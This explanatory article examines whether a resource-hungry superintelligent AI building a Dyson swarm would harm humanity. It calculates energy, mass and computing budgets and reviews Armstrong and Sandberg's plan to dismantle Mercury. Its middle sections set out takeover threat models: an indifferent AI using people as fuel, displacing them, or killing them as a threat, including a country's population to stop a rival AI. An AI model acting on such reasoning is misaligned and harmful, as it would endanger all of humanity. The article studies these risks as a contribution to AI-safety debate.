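# Would an AI that consumes the solar system also consume humanity? Resource limits, Dyson spheres and when humans become targets

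## The scenario and three ways it could harm humans

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence have described versions of a scenario in which AI systems run an industry and keep expanding it. The industry begins with data centres, power stations and factories on Earth. Later its machines mine the asteroids and planets, and eventually they surround the Sun with equipment that captures nearly all of its light. Humans live on Earth throughout. The question is whether this expansion would harm them, and if so, at what stage and why.

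Some people argue that the solar system holds so much matter and energy that an AI would never need the Earth. Others think that being small would not protect humanity. Much of the disagreement comes from treating "harm" as a single thing, when an AI could have different reasons for hurting people at different times.

### Dyson spheres and the Kardashev scale

A Dyson sphere is a structure that captures most of a star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the idea its first scientific treatment in 1960. Replying to letters soon afterwards, he explained that he meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, and that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible". Science fiction, however, usually shows a solid ball with the star inside.

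Wright (2020) explains the reasons in *Dyson Spheres*, and the simplest is gravitational. Inside a uniform hollow sphere, the pulls from all its parts cancel, so the shell and the star exert no net force on each other. Nothing keeps the star in the centre, so a small push sets the shell drifting, and it eventually hits the star unless engines keep correcting its position.

A Dyson swarm avoids the problem because it is made of separate collectors, units that turn sunlight into usable power, and each one orbits the Sun as a planet does. The swarm also has an advantage that matters more here. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) points out that the first collectors can deliver power long before the last ones exist, and that some of that power can go into making more collectors.

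Astronomers place such projects on a scale that the Russian astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which sorts civilisations only by energy use. Ćirković (2016) reviews its history, including a revision proposed by the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1973, which moved the first type up to a rounder figure and spaced the types evenly, each using ten billion times as much energy as the one before.

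| Type | Energy source | Kardashev's figure | Sagan's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planet | 4 × 10¹² watts | 10¹⁶ watts |
| 2 | A star | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 10²⁶ watts |
| 3 | A galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 10³⁶ watts |

Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale allows fractions. A civilisation that uses P watts has type K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10. Humanity used about 1.77 × 10¹³ watts in 2012, which gives 0.72. A swarm that caught all the Sun's output, some 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would collect about twenty trillion times as much power, which gives just over 2.

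All the sunlight that strikes the Earth amounts to 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts, or Type 1.1, which is only about ten thousand times the power people used in 2012. An industry expanding toward Type 2 therefore needs more than this while nearly all of its growth is still ahead.

### From Dyson's biosphere to star-sized computers

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson urged astronomers to look for the waste heat of advanced alien civilisations. To make his case, he had to show that a civilisation could plausibly try to use up its solar system. He assumed that matter and energy ultimately limit any technical species. At 1 per cent growth a year, he calculated, population and industry increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. Taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over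 a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would make a layer two or three metres thick, enough for a habitat and its machinery.

Dyson concluded that population pressure would drive an intelligent species to live in "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star". He added that he was not predicting this for our solar system.

In Dyson's paper, a growing population builds the sphere as a home for itself, so there are no bystanders. Bystanders appear only if the scenario is changed so that machines take the place of the growing population.

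The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

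Today, superintelligence usually means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) write that an intelligence explosion might lead to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. This higher standard suits the present scenario better, since even a very clever machine would need the output of an industrial civilisation to take planets apart.

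In the late 1990s Robert Bradbury combined the two ideas. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999), a draft he labelled as unreviewed, proposed building computers around a star. He announced the name in a mailing-list message titled *M-Brains trump J-Brains*. It comes from Russian nesting dolls, because the design consists of Dyson spheres one inside another. The innermost layer runs on starlight and gives off heat, the next layer runs on that heat, and so on outward. This lets the computers do as much calculation as possible with the star's energy before it escapes.

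Professional astronomers have since taken up the idea. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of about 25 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who discussed machine minds powered by stars and, mainly, by giant black holes. It explains that computing is a plausible use for so much energy because people on Earth have kept finding new uses for computers as the machines became more efficient, and demand has shown no obvious limit. This is not evidence that anyone will build such a thing, but astronomers do study the scenario's end point, and the literature on it long predates the current worry about AI.

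### Why an AI would want the Sun, and what indifference means

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Energy is the standard example, because more of it helps a machine prove theorems, cure diseases or win at chess. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI with a hundred aims would have a reason to enclose the Sun even if only one of those aims always benefited a little from a little more energy. Researchers have tried to prove theorems about how generally this holds.

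None of those aims has to involve hostility towards people. In his best-known sentence on the subject, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar example in 2003, in which a superintelligence's only final goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories first, because that is where it happens to be, and then does the same to larger and larger parts of space.

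Both examples involve an indifferent AI, one that gives human survival no weight, for or against. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, considers what a truly indifferent AI would do and leaves aside whether a real one would be indifferent. In a comment under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that minds tend to have messy preferences, and that an AI could easily care a little about the civilisation that made it, in one direction or the other. He considers death by pure indifference possible but less likely than several other routes. The indifferent AI is still the right place to start, because the argument from the size of the solar system is supposed to work even for an AI that does not care about humans.

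### The claim that the solar system is big enough

A common argument holds that the Earth is such a small part of the solar system that superintelligent machines will find everything they need elsewhere and leave it alone. Yudkowsky attributes this argument to effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, though he is their opponent and they may not put it the way he does. People outside the movement also defend the factual premise. Christiano, for example, guesses that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

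A variant of this argument starts from how much the AI needs rather than how much nature can supply. On this view, an AI that wants the computing power of a whole star has no use for humanity, because eight billion people, their land and their machines would add a negligible amount.

People often combine the two arguments, but they rest on conflicting assumptions about how much the AI wants. The first works best for an AI with moderate needs, which can take a few asteroids and stop. The second assumes an AI with needs so large that human bodies are negligible as raw material. But an AI that wants the Sun's entire output would also take the light that now reaches the Earth.

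Both versions depend on the share of its total resources that an AI would give up by leaving the Earth habitable. For sunlight alone, Yudkowsky puts this share at about half a billionth. The two sides agree that the share is tiny, but they dispute whether an indifferent AI would give up even that much.

### Material, displacement and threat

"Use as material" means that an AI harms humans by consuming their bodies or the living world for matter or energy. For example, a machine could burn forests, crops and people as fuel. Soares observes that animals already use other living things as fuel, and that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. In his view, the biosphere is worth taking as soon as it yields more energy than harvesting it requires.

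"Displacement" means harm that occurs because an AI takes or spoils the land, sunlight, air or climate that people need to live. If a swarm of solar collectors encloses the Sun, the Earth freezes. Christiano thinks a less exotic version matters much more, in which the by-products of very fast industrial growth wreck the climate and kill people long before anyone has built a Dyson sphere.

"Removal as a threat" means that an AI harms humans because they might resist it or build a rival AI. For example, it might kill a country's population because engineers there are close to finishing a second superintelligence. Soares considers this reason sufficient by itself, because people who have just built one superintelligence can probably build another, and he expects an AI to find it easier to get rid of them than to watch them all forever. Christiano accepts the danger mainly for weaker AIs, which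 might kill or threaten people while still struggling for control. He argues that a very powerful AI could guard itself against humanity with a trivial share of its resources.

One event can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, an AI that seizes a country's power stations takes something people need to live and also weakens their ability to fight back. The headings classify harms by why they happen, which determines what would prevent them.

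The size of the solar system matters most to the risk that humans are used as material. If an asteroid supplies the same metals and carbon as a city with less effort, an indifferent AI has no reason to dismantle the city for them. The argument from size also has some force against displacement, but only for part of the AI's expansion. Space is a good place for heavy industry, partly because, as Curtis and colleagues mention, it has no atmosphere or biosphere for waste heat to damage. An AI that could choose freely might well move its industry there. At the start it cannot choose freely, because the factories, mines and launch sites are all on Earth and it cannot yet reach Jupiter to use its mass. Later, a complete Dyson swarm intercepts sunlight in every direction, including the light that would otherwise reach Earth.

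The argument has almost no bearing on whether an AI would remove humans as a threat. How dangerous people are to an AI depends on what they know and can build. A few thousand researchers with a large data centre have negligible mass compared with a planet, but they are the humans a newly dominant AI would have most reason to fear.

The three harms also differ in timing. The motive to remove humans as a threat is strongest while the AI is weak enough to lose, which probably means early, before it has much industry in space. Displacement could come in two periods, first while industry is expanding on the Earth's surface and again when the collectors begin to dim the Sun. Use as material might also come early, if living matter is the nearest fuel. Otherwise it would not come until resource exhaustion, the point at which an AI has no untouched source of a given resource that is easier to use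 than what humans hold. That point comes at different times for different resources. For example, a swarm could capture the last of the sunlight while most of Jupiter was still in place.

The discussion so far assumes a single AI, which is far from certain. Curtis and colleagues note that communication delays in a swarm around a star like the Sun would be on the order of ten minutes. They suspect that these delays may matter more than the power supply in determining whether the swarm behaves as one mind or as a loose federation of many. Christiano points out that if AI systems as a group expand a few days sooner, they gain almost nothing in the long run, but one AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share of everything. That gives it a reason to grab whatever is closest, however small. He considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI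 takeover.

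## How much matter, energy and computing power humans and the Earth represent

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing humanity would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. Basic physics is enough to check this, but the result depends on which resource one counts. Human bodies make up far less than a trillionth of the mass of all the planets, and the Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. The Earth's mass, however, is about a fifth of one per cent of the planets' total, which gives much less support to the hope that humanity is safe because its share of resources is so small.

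### Sunlight

The Sun gives off about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts (a watt is one joule of energy per second). By the time this light has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m / 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun's output times this share is the 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts that strike the planet. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of that and reflects the rest, according to Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*. The same paper puts humanity's total energy use in 2025 at 1.9 × 10¹³ watts and the electricity use of the world's data centres at 55 billion watts. The sunlight striking the Earth is thus about three million times what the data centres use.

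### People and the living world as fuel

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the biomass of every kingdom of life. It measures biomass in carbon because the water content of organisms varies so much. BioNumbers, a Harvard database, lists the paper's total as about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. A breakdown in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2* assigns 450 to 460 billion tonnes of carbon to plants, 2 billion to animals and 0.06 billion to humans.

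According to *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, Bar-On and colleagues assume that animals are 70 per cent water and that carbon makes up half of the rest, so carbon is 15 per cent of body mass. Dividing the 6 × 10¹⁰ kg of carbon in human bodies by 0.15 gives a total human mass of 4 × 10¹¹ kg, or about 50 kg for each of eight billion people, children included. The same factor gives 3.7 × 10¹⁵ kg for all living things, though this estimate is rougher and probably too high, since wood is drier than flesh.

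*Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) treats the Earth as a chemical battery that photosynthesis charged slowly and that humans are discharging fast. An AlterNet news report on this work (2015) gives 35 zettajoules (3.5 × 10²² joules) for the 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon that living things held in Roman times, or 35 million joules per kilogram of carbon. This is close to the figure for glucose, which releases 2.8 million joules per mole and contains 72 grams of carbon per mole, or 39 million joules per kilogram of carbon.

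Burned as fuel, the human race would yield 6 × 10¹⁰ kg of carbon × 3.5 × 10⁷ J/kg = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ joules, which the Sun gives off in 5.5 nanoseconds. The true figure may be nearer ten nanoseconds, because bodies contain more fat and protein than wood does, and fat and protein hold more energy per kilogram of carbon. All life on Earth would yield 1.9 × 10²² joules, or 50 microseconds of the Sun's output.

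For an AI that had not yet left the Earth, current human energy use is a more relevant comparison than the output of the whole Sun. The living world holds as much energy as humanity uses in 32 years. Gurses assumes that power stations burning biomass turn 30 per cent of the heat into electricity. At that efficiency, burning all human bodies could run the data centres of 2025 for a little over four months, ignoring the energy lost in boiling off the water.

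Even at this early stage, though, fossil fuels are a better fuel than people and forests. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2* also lists 941 billion tonnes of carbon in coal, oil and gas. That is 1.7 times as much as in all living things, and it is in concentrated deposits that industry already knows how to extract. An AI short of energy would probably extract fossil fuels before it turned to forests.

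In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. Averaged over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the living world holds 38 million joules per square metre. Sunlight averages 340 watts per square metre over day and night, or 29 million joules a day, so burning the biosphere would yield only about 1.3 times as much energy as a day's sunlight.

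Soares's number is somewhat closer to correct for land, where most living matter is. If all the plants stand on the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, they hold about 106 million joules per square metre, or 3.6 days of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. Air and clouds stop part of that light, so the plants hold perhaps six or seven days of the sunlight that reaches the ground. Holding ten days of sunlight, measured at the top of the atmosphere, would require about 8 kg of carbon per square metre, an amount found in forest. Soares's number is thus too high by a factor of about eight for the planet as a whole, but about right for well-wooded land.

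The correction barely weakens his argument, which needs only a net gain in energy, but it shows how quickly that gain runs out. An AI can burn a given forest only once, and solar collectors on the same ground would produce more energy than the fire within days or weeks, depending on how efficient each was. The land under the forest is worth much more to a growing industry than the wood, so displacement is a more serious prospect than use as fuel.

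### Matter, and the energy needed to pull the Earth apart

Burning releases only a minute part of the energy in matter. The maximum that any process could extract is given by E = mc², which for all human bodies is 4 × 10¹¹ kg × 9 × 10¹⁶ J/kg = 3.6 × 10²⁸ joules, or 94 seconds of solar output. Nobody knows how to convert ordinary matter completely into energy, so fusion is more realistic. Hydrogen makes up about a tenth of a human body by mass and releases 0.7 per cent of its mass-energy when it fuses into helium. Fusing all the hydrogen in all human bodies would therefore release as much energy as the Sun does in about a fifteenth of a second. The oceans hold billions of times as much hydrogen as human bodies do.

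Planets are valuable mainly as building material, and to use one an AI must lift its matter against gravity. For a uniform ball of mass M and radius R, the energy needed to carry every part of it away to a great distance is

E = 3GM² / 5R

where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth this gives 2.2 × 10³² joules, or 6.8 days of solar output. The Earth's dense core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or seven and a half days. So one week of the Sun's light, if an AI could apply all of it to the task, is enough to take the Earth to pieces, leaving aside how the machinery would do it. The same formula gives 170 years for Jupiter, well below the 800 years that Dyson used. Wright puts it at less than 1,000.

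The table gives each amount of energy as the time the Sun takes to emit it. The masses of the planets and the Sun are standard textbook values.

| Object | Mass (kg) | Energy as fuel | Energy to pull it apart | Full mass-energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 nanoseconds | – | 94 seconds |
| The living world | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 50 microseconds | – | 10 days |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | – | 78 minutes | 2.5 million years |
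| The Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | – | about a week | 44 million years |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | – | 170 years | 14 billion years |
| The Sun | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | – | 30 million years | 15 trillion years |

The one-week figure assumes that the Dyson swarm already exists. With only the sunlight striking the Earth, an AI would need some 40 million years to dismantle the planet, and with humanity's present energy supply it would need hundreds of billions of years. Dismantling the Earth is therefore not a concern until an AI has spread far into space.

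Human bodies make up less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass (about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴), so no builder would look for material there first. How much the Earth matters as a source depends on which material an AI wants. The Earth has one 447th of the mass of all the planets, and most of the rest is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. But it has about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets.

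### What computing costs: Landauer's limit and Lloyd's limit

Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit, a single 0 or 1. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature, in kelvins, at which the computer releases heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* traces the limit to the fact that the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions, so information never vanishes. When a computer erases a bit, the information has to go somewhere else, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must produce heat this way, but Rolf Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must. An AND gate loses information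 because its two inputs can't be worked out from an output of 0. A NOT gate only flips its input, which can always be flipped back, so in principle it can run without producing heat.

At 300 K the Sun's output could power 3.83 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second. Wright obtains about 10⁴⁷ operations per second for a Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, allowing for its imperfect efficiency and a working temperature of 390 K. Bradbury estimated only 10⁴² for his Matrioshka brain because he assumed a much higher energy use of 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation.

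Colder computers can do more with the same energy. At the temperature of empty space, 2.7 K, erasing a bit takes about a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature, and Wright calculates that the Sun could then support about 10⁴⁹ operations per second. But cold objects radiate weakly, so they need a much larger surface to shed the same heat. Gurses calculates that a sphere shedding 10²⁶ watts at 300 K would fit just inside the Earth's orbit. At 3 K its radius would be about a quarter of a light-year. In Wright's analysis, doubling the computing power of a Dyson sphere takes sixteen times as much material.

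An AI that already had all the sunlight could still compute more by adding matter, but it would run short quickly, because all the planets together have only 1.4 times the mass of Jupiter. If it spread the planets into a shell of fixed thickness and got the full benefit of the extra surface, its computing power would grow with the fourth root of mass. Leaving out the Earth would then reduce computing power by a quarter of 1/447, or about 0.06 per cent. That is small, but it is more than a million times the fraction of sunlight that the Earth intercepts, which is half a billionth. These assumptions are generous, since hydrogen is a poor building material and an AI might make thinner shells or mine the Sun. They still show that the sunlight figure understates how much computing power an AI short of mass would lose by sparing the Earth.

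Computers could also get around Landauer's limit. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any calculation using only operations that lose no information. Such a reversible computer would still make errors, and *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out that correcting them means erasing bits, which takes at least the energy Landauer's limit requires. If engineers could keep errors very rare, though, sunlight would no longer limit computing.

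Lloyd derived a different limit that also applies to reversible computers. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to passing through 2E/πħ distinguishable states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and a computer can't perform logical operations faster than that. A one-kilogram computer that used all its mass-energy to compute, which Lloyd calls the "ultimate laptop", could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

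Lloyd's limit depends on the energy a computer contains, while Landauer's depends on the energy it uses up. A one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit would be about four thousand times as fast as a room-temperature computer running at Landauer's limit on the Sun's entire output. Lloyd gives no guarantee that anyone can approach his limit. In real computers, nearly all the energy is locked up as mass and almost none is available for logic. But if computers ever moved closer to Lloyd's limit, mass would become the scarce resource and sunlight would matter less.

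### Brains and present-day chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Its computing power is hard to estimate because nobody agrees on what counts as one operation in a brain. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He measures computation in FLOPs, each an arithmetic operation on two numbers with decimal points, and computing power in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s).

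Carlsmith used several methods to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. One estimates what is needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. Another takes the computing that machines use to imitate one part, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses Landauer's limit to calculate the most computing that the brain's energy could support. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He is a philosopher by training and stresses that the science is far from settled.

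*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how much machine thinking each level of the Kardashev scale could support. The formula is C = fPη, where P is a civilisation's total power, f is the fraction used for computing and η is the number of operations its hardware performs per joule. Sharma sets η at 10¹² FLOPs per joule for 2026 hardware, well below what manufacturers advertise, because real machines lose energy to cooling, networks and moving data.

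| Computer | Power (watts) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain (Carlsmith's 10¹⁵) | 20 | 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| All human brains | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| All of humanity's energy, 2026 chips | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| All sunlight striking the Earth, 2026 chips | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOPs |
| The whole Sun, 2026 chips | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10³⁸ FLOPs |
| The whole Sun at Landauer's limit, 300 K | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures |
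| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | – | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations |

The last two rows count simpler operations than the others, since a single FLOP involves many changes of individual bits.

Sharma assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure. On that basis, the Sun's output could run 3.8 × 10²² brain-equivalents on 2026 chips, and humanity's present energy supply could run two billion if it were used for nothing else. Sharma puts the uncertainty at a factor of ten or more either way and does not claim that chips with a brain's computing power would make a mind. In his view, machine thinking is limited today by how much of its energy humanity assigns to it, and much more is physically possible.

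### An AI that needs a star and an AI that wants one

The argument that AI's demand for computing power makes humanity irrelevant can rest on either of two claims. The first is that superintelligence requires so much computing power that an AI must go to space to get it. The second is that an AI will always seek more computing power, however much it has.

The claim is weak as a statement of a minimum requirement. A human brain runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match the brain would take one kilowatt at Sharma's figure for 2026 chips. Even 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers unlikely to be necessary, would take a billion watts, less than the 1.2 billion watts Gurses lists for a single planned computing campus.

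Carlsmith emphasises that training an AI system uses far more computing than running the finished system. Earth can still supply the energy for training. Sharma calculates that a leading training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs consumes about 83 million kilowatt-hours, or several days of Estonia's electricity. Memory and the speed of moving data may limit a machine before arithmetic does, but meeting those needs doesn't require a star's energy either.

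A superintelligence presumably needs more computing power than one human brain, but nobody knows how much more. If it needed as much as all 8.1 billion human brains together, at Sharma's higher figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each, running it on 2026 chips would take 8 × 10¹³ watts. That is about four times humanity's present energy supply and about one part in 2,000 of the sunlight striking the Earth. Building such a computer would be a huge project, but it would fit on this planet, and chips as efficient as the brain would need only a fraction of the power.

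*On Eating the Sun* predicts that AI will turn most of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years. The essay similarly concedes that developing the necessary technology probably doesn't require the Sun, because "eating the Earth" would supply enough energy for the computing involved. Consuming the Earth would still endanger everyone living on it.

An AI that can become superintelligent without leaving the Earth will release its waste heat here. By Gurses's figures, an extra 10¹⁶ watts of heat, from reactors for example, would warm an Earth-sized body by about five degrees. On 2026 chips, that much power would run a trillion brain-equivalents, more than a hundred times the computing power of all human brains. An AI could therefore grow that large, and harm people badly through heat alone, without launching any collectors.

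Unlimited demand is a better argument, at least for human bodies. *On Eating the Sun* starts from Lloyd's limit and treats mass-energy as the material for computers, which an advanced AI would need in much larger amounts than power. Human bodies contain about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's mass. Their share of computing power is larger but still tiny. All human brains together, again at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each, amount to about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the computing that the Sun could power on 2026 chips. An AI that wants computing on this scale would gain almost nothing by taking over human brains.

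An AI with an unlimited appetite for resources would not necessarily spare the Earth for being small, because no amount would be too small to take. The sunlight that now strikes the Earth could run about 17 trillion brain-equivalents on 2026 chips, or about 2,000 for every person alive. The essay predicts that the Sun will be consumed whether there is a single coordinated AI or a crowd of competitors, since even a coordinated AI can always rebuild its machines into something else later.

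Using the Earth's matter might even give an AI more computing in the long run. With the shell described above, an AI that had used all the other planets would need about a week of solar output to pull the Earth apart, and would gain about 0.06 per cent more computing from then on. The Sun has about five billion years left, and the extra computing would make up for the energy used in a little over 30 years, or a few thousand years if the AI's machinery wasted 99 per cent of the energy.

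## Engineering studies of a Dyson swarm and searches for existing ones

An AI that already had the Sun's whole output could take a planet apart quickly. Getting from a first solar panel to that output is harder. *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Armstrong and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known attempt to work out how to do it. The paper set out to show that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's energy, collected by a Dyson swarm built with material from Mercury.

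Armstrong and Sandberg use a method they call exploratory engineering, which means working out which machines the known laws of physics allow, without saying when anyone could build them. They also assume that people will eventually be able to copy whatever happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task people can do, including building more machines. The second assumption matters most because it lets a small mining operation grow into a huge one without further human labour.

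### Taking Mercury apart

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining machines and mass drivers, which are electric launchers that throw material off the planet. Factories in space turn the material into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto a heat engine or solar cells. The collectors beam power back to Mercury to launch material for more collectors.

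A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the planet's 3.3 × 10²³ kg is usable, which gives

0.5 × 3.3 × 10²³ kg / 4.21 × 10²² m² = 3.92 kg per square metre

or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They consider this ample, and expect a real collector to be a much thinner film on a frame of struts.

They also assume that a third of the sunlight reaching a collector arrives at Mercury as useful power. A tenth of that power lifts material, at nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest is lost or goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing. Turning raw material into working collectors and placing them in the right orbit takes five years.

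On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Taken literally, the five-year processing time means the last collectors would start work around year 36.

### How much depends on the processing time

Nearly all of those three decades is spent waiting for the factories, and very little is spent gathering energy. A square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts at Mercury's distance and delivers 3,000, 300 of which go to lifting material off Mercury. Building it takes 7.8 kg of Mercury, because half the material is waste, and lifting that much takes 71 million joules. At 300 watts, the collector supplies that much energy in 2.7 days.

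A simplified version of the model makes this easier to see. If P is the available power and τ the processing time, new collectors start work at a rate set by the power that was available when their material left the planet:

dP/dt = P(t − τ) / 2.7 days

Power then settles into exponential growth at a rate λ that satisfies λe^(λτ) = 1/(2.7 days). Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings.

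| Processing time | Doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 88 days (one orbit of Mercury) | 24 days | 3.5 years |

The simplified model ignores that Mercury's gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. It gives 36 years where Armstrong and Sandberg found 31, so it is better for comparing cases than for predicting dates. A faster factory matters far more than a larger starting number of panels. Starting with a thousand times as many panels would save only about seven years in the five-year case.

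Armstrong and Sandberg chose the five-year processing time as a cautious guess rather than deriving it from physics. They also treat energy and a fixed delay as the only limits, which assumes that the right number of smelters, launchers and repair machines would always be ready. Sandberg has since said that his main headache is not knowing how to work out how many of each machine to build at each moment. The study is good evidence that a self-copying industry would need decades rather than millions of years, provided that it can shed its heat, but much weaker evidence that such an industry is possible.

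### Heat on Mercury and the limit on focusing sunlight

One critic objected that nobody can focus sunlight onto Mercury strongly enough. Mirrors and lenses can't make a target hotter than the source of the light, because a machine running between the two could then produce free energy, violating the second law of thermodynamics. The most sunlight that mirrors can deliver to Mercury is therefore the Sun's output divided by the square of the number of times wider the Sun is than Mercury. The critic calculated a limit of 10¹⁵ watts by assuming that the Sun is half a million times as wide. It is only 285 times as wide, so the limit is nearer 5 × 10²¹ watts, which is still some 27,000 times less than the design's finished swarm would deliver.

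Sandberg replied that he and Armstrong had assumed the collectors would convert sunlight into electricity or microwaves before sending it, rather than aim it at the planet with mirrors. This answers the objection, because the second law limits the focusing of heat but does not limit electricity in the same way. A solar-powered laser can heat a target above the temperature of the Sun's surface, as long as the rest of the energy leaves as waste heat at the panels and the laser.

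*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post on the design, calculates that Mercury would reach about 97,000 K if it received the Sun's whole output and had to radiate it all away. Mercury's iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant solid known melts at around 4,000 K, so the launch equipment would fail long before the swarm was complete.

The power Mercury's surface can radiate at a given temperature limits how fast anyone can lift material from it. The table shows the least time a builder would need to supply the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules required to take Mercury apart. The middle column assumes, as the post does, that each joule of lifting produces one joule of heat. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, and treats the other nine-tenths as heat released on the planet. This overstates the heat, since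 much of the processing happens in space.

| Surface temperature | One joule of heat per joule of lifting | Nine joules of heat per joule of lifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 7,700 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 480 years |

The post discusses several ways round the problem. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would not work, because the Sun's full output would warm all of Mercury by more than a degree per second. Boiling the planet away could lift material off it, since iron atoms at 97,000 K move faster than Mercury's escape velocity, but the builder would then have to catch the vapour. Using the pressure of sunlight to spin Mercury until it breaks apart would take around 11 years with a finished swarm, which the builder would not yet have.

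The most promising solutions avoid dismantling all of Mercury. Asteroids have far more surface for their mass, so they shed heat more easily, and their gravity is so weak that lifting material off them takes little energy. Lighter collectors would also help. Sandberg now prefers very light foil, which he says means "Mercury is safe" because he would need only the largest asteroids.

### From a Jupiter mass to a tenth of the asteroid belt

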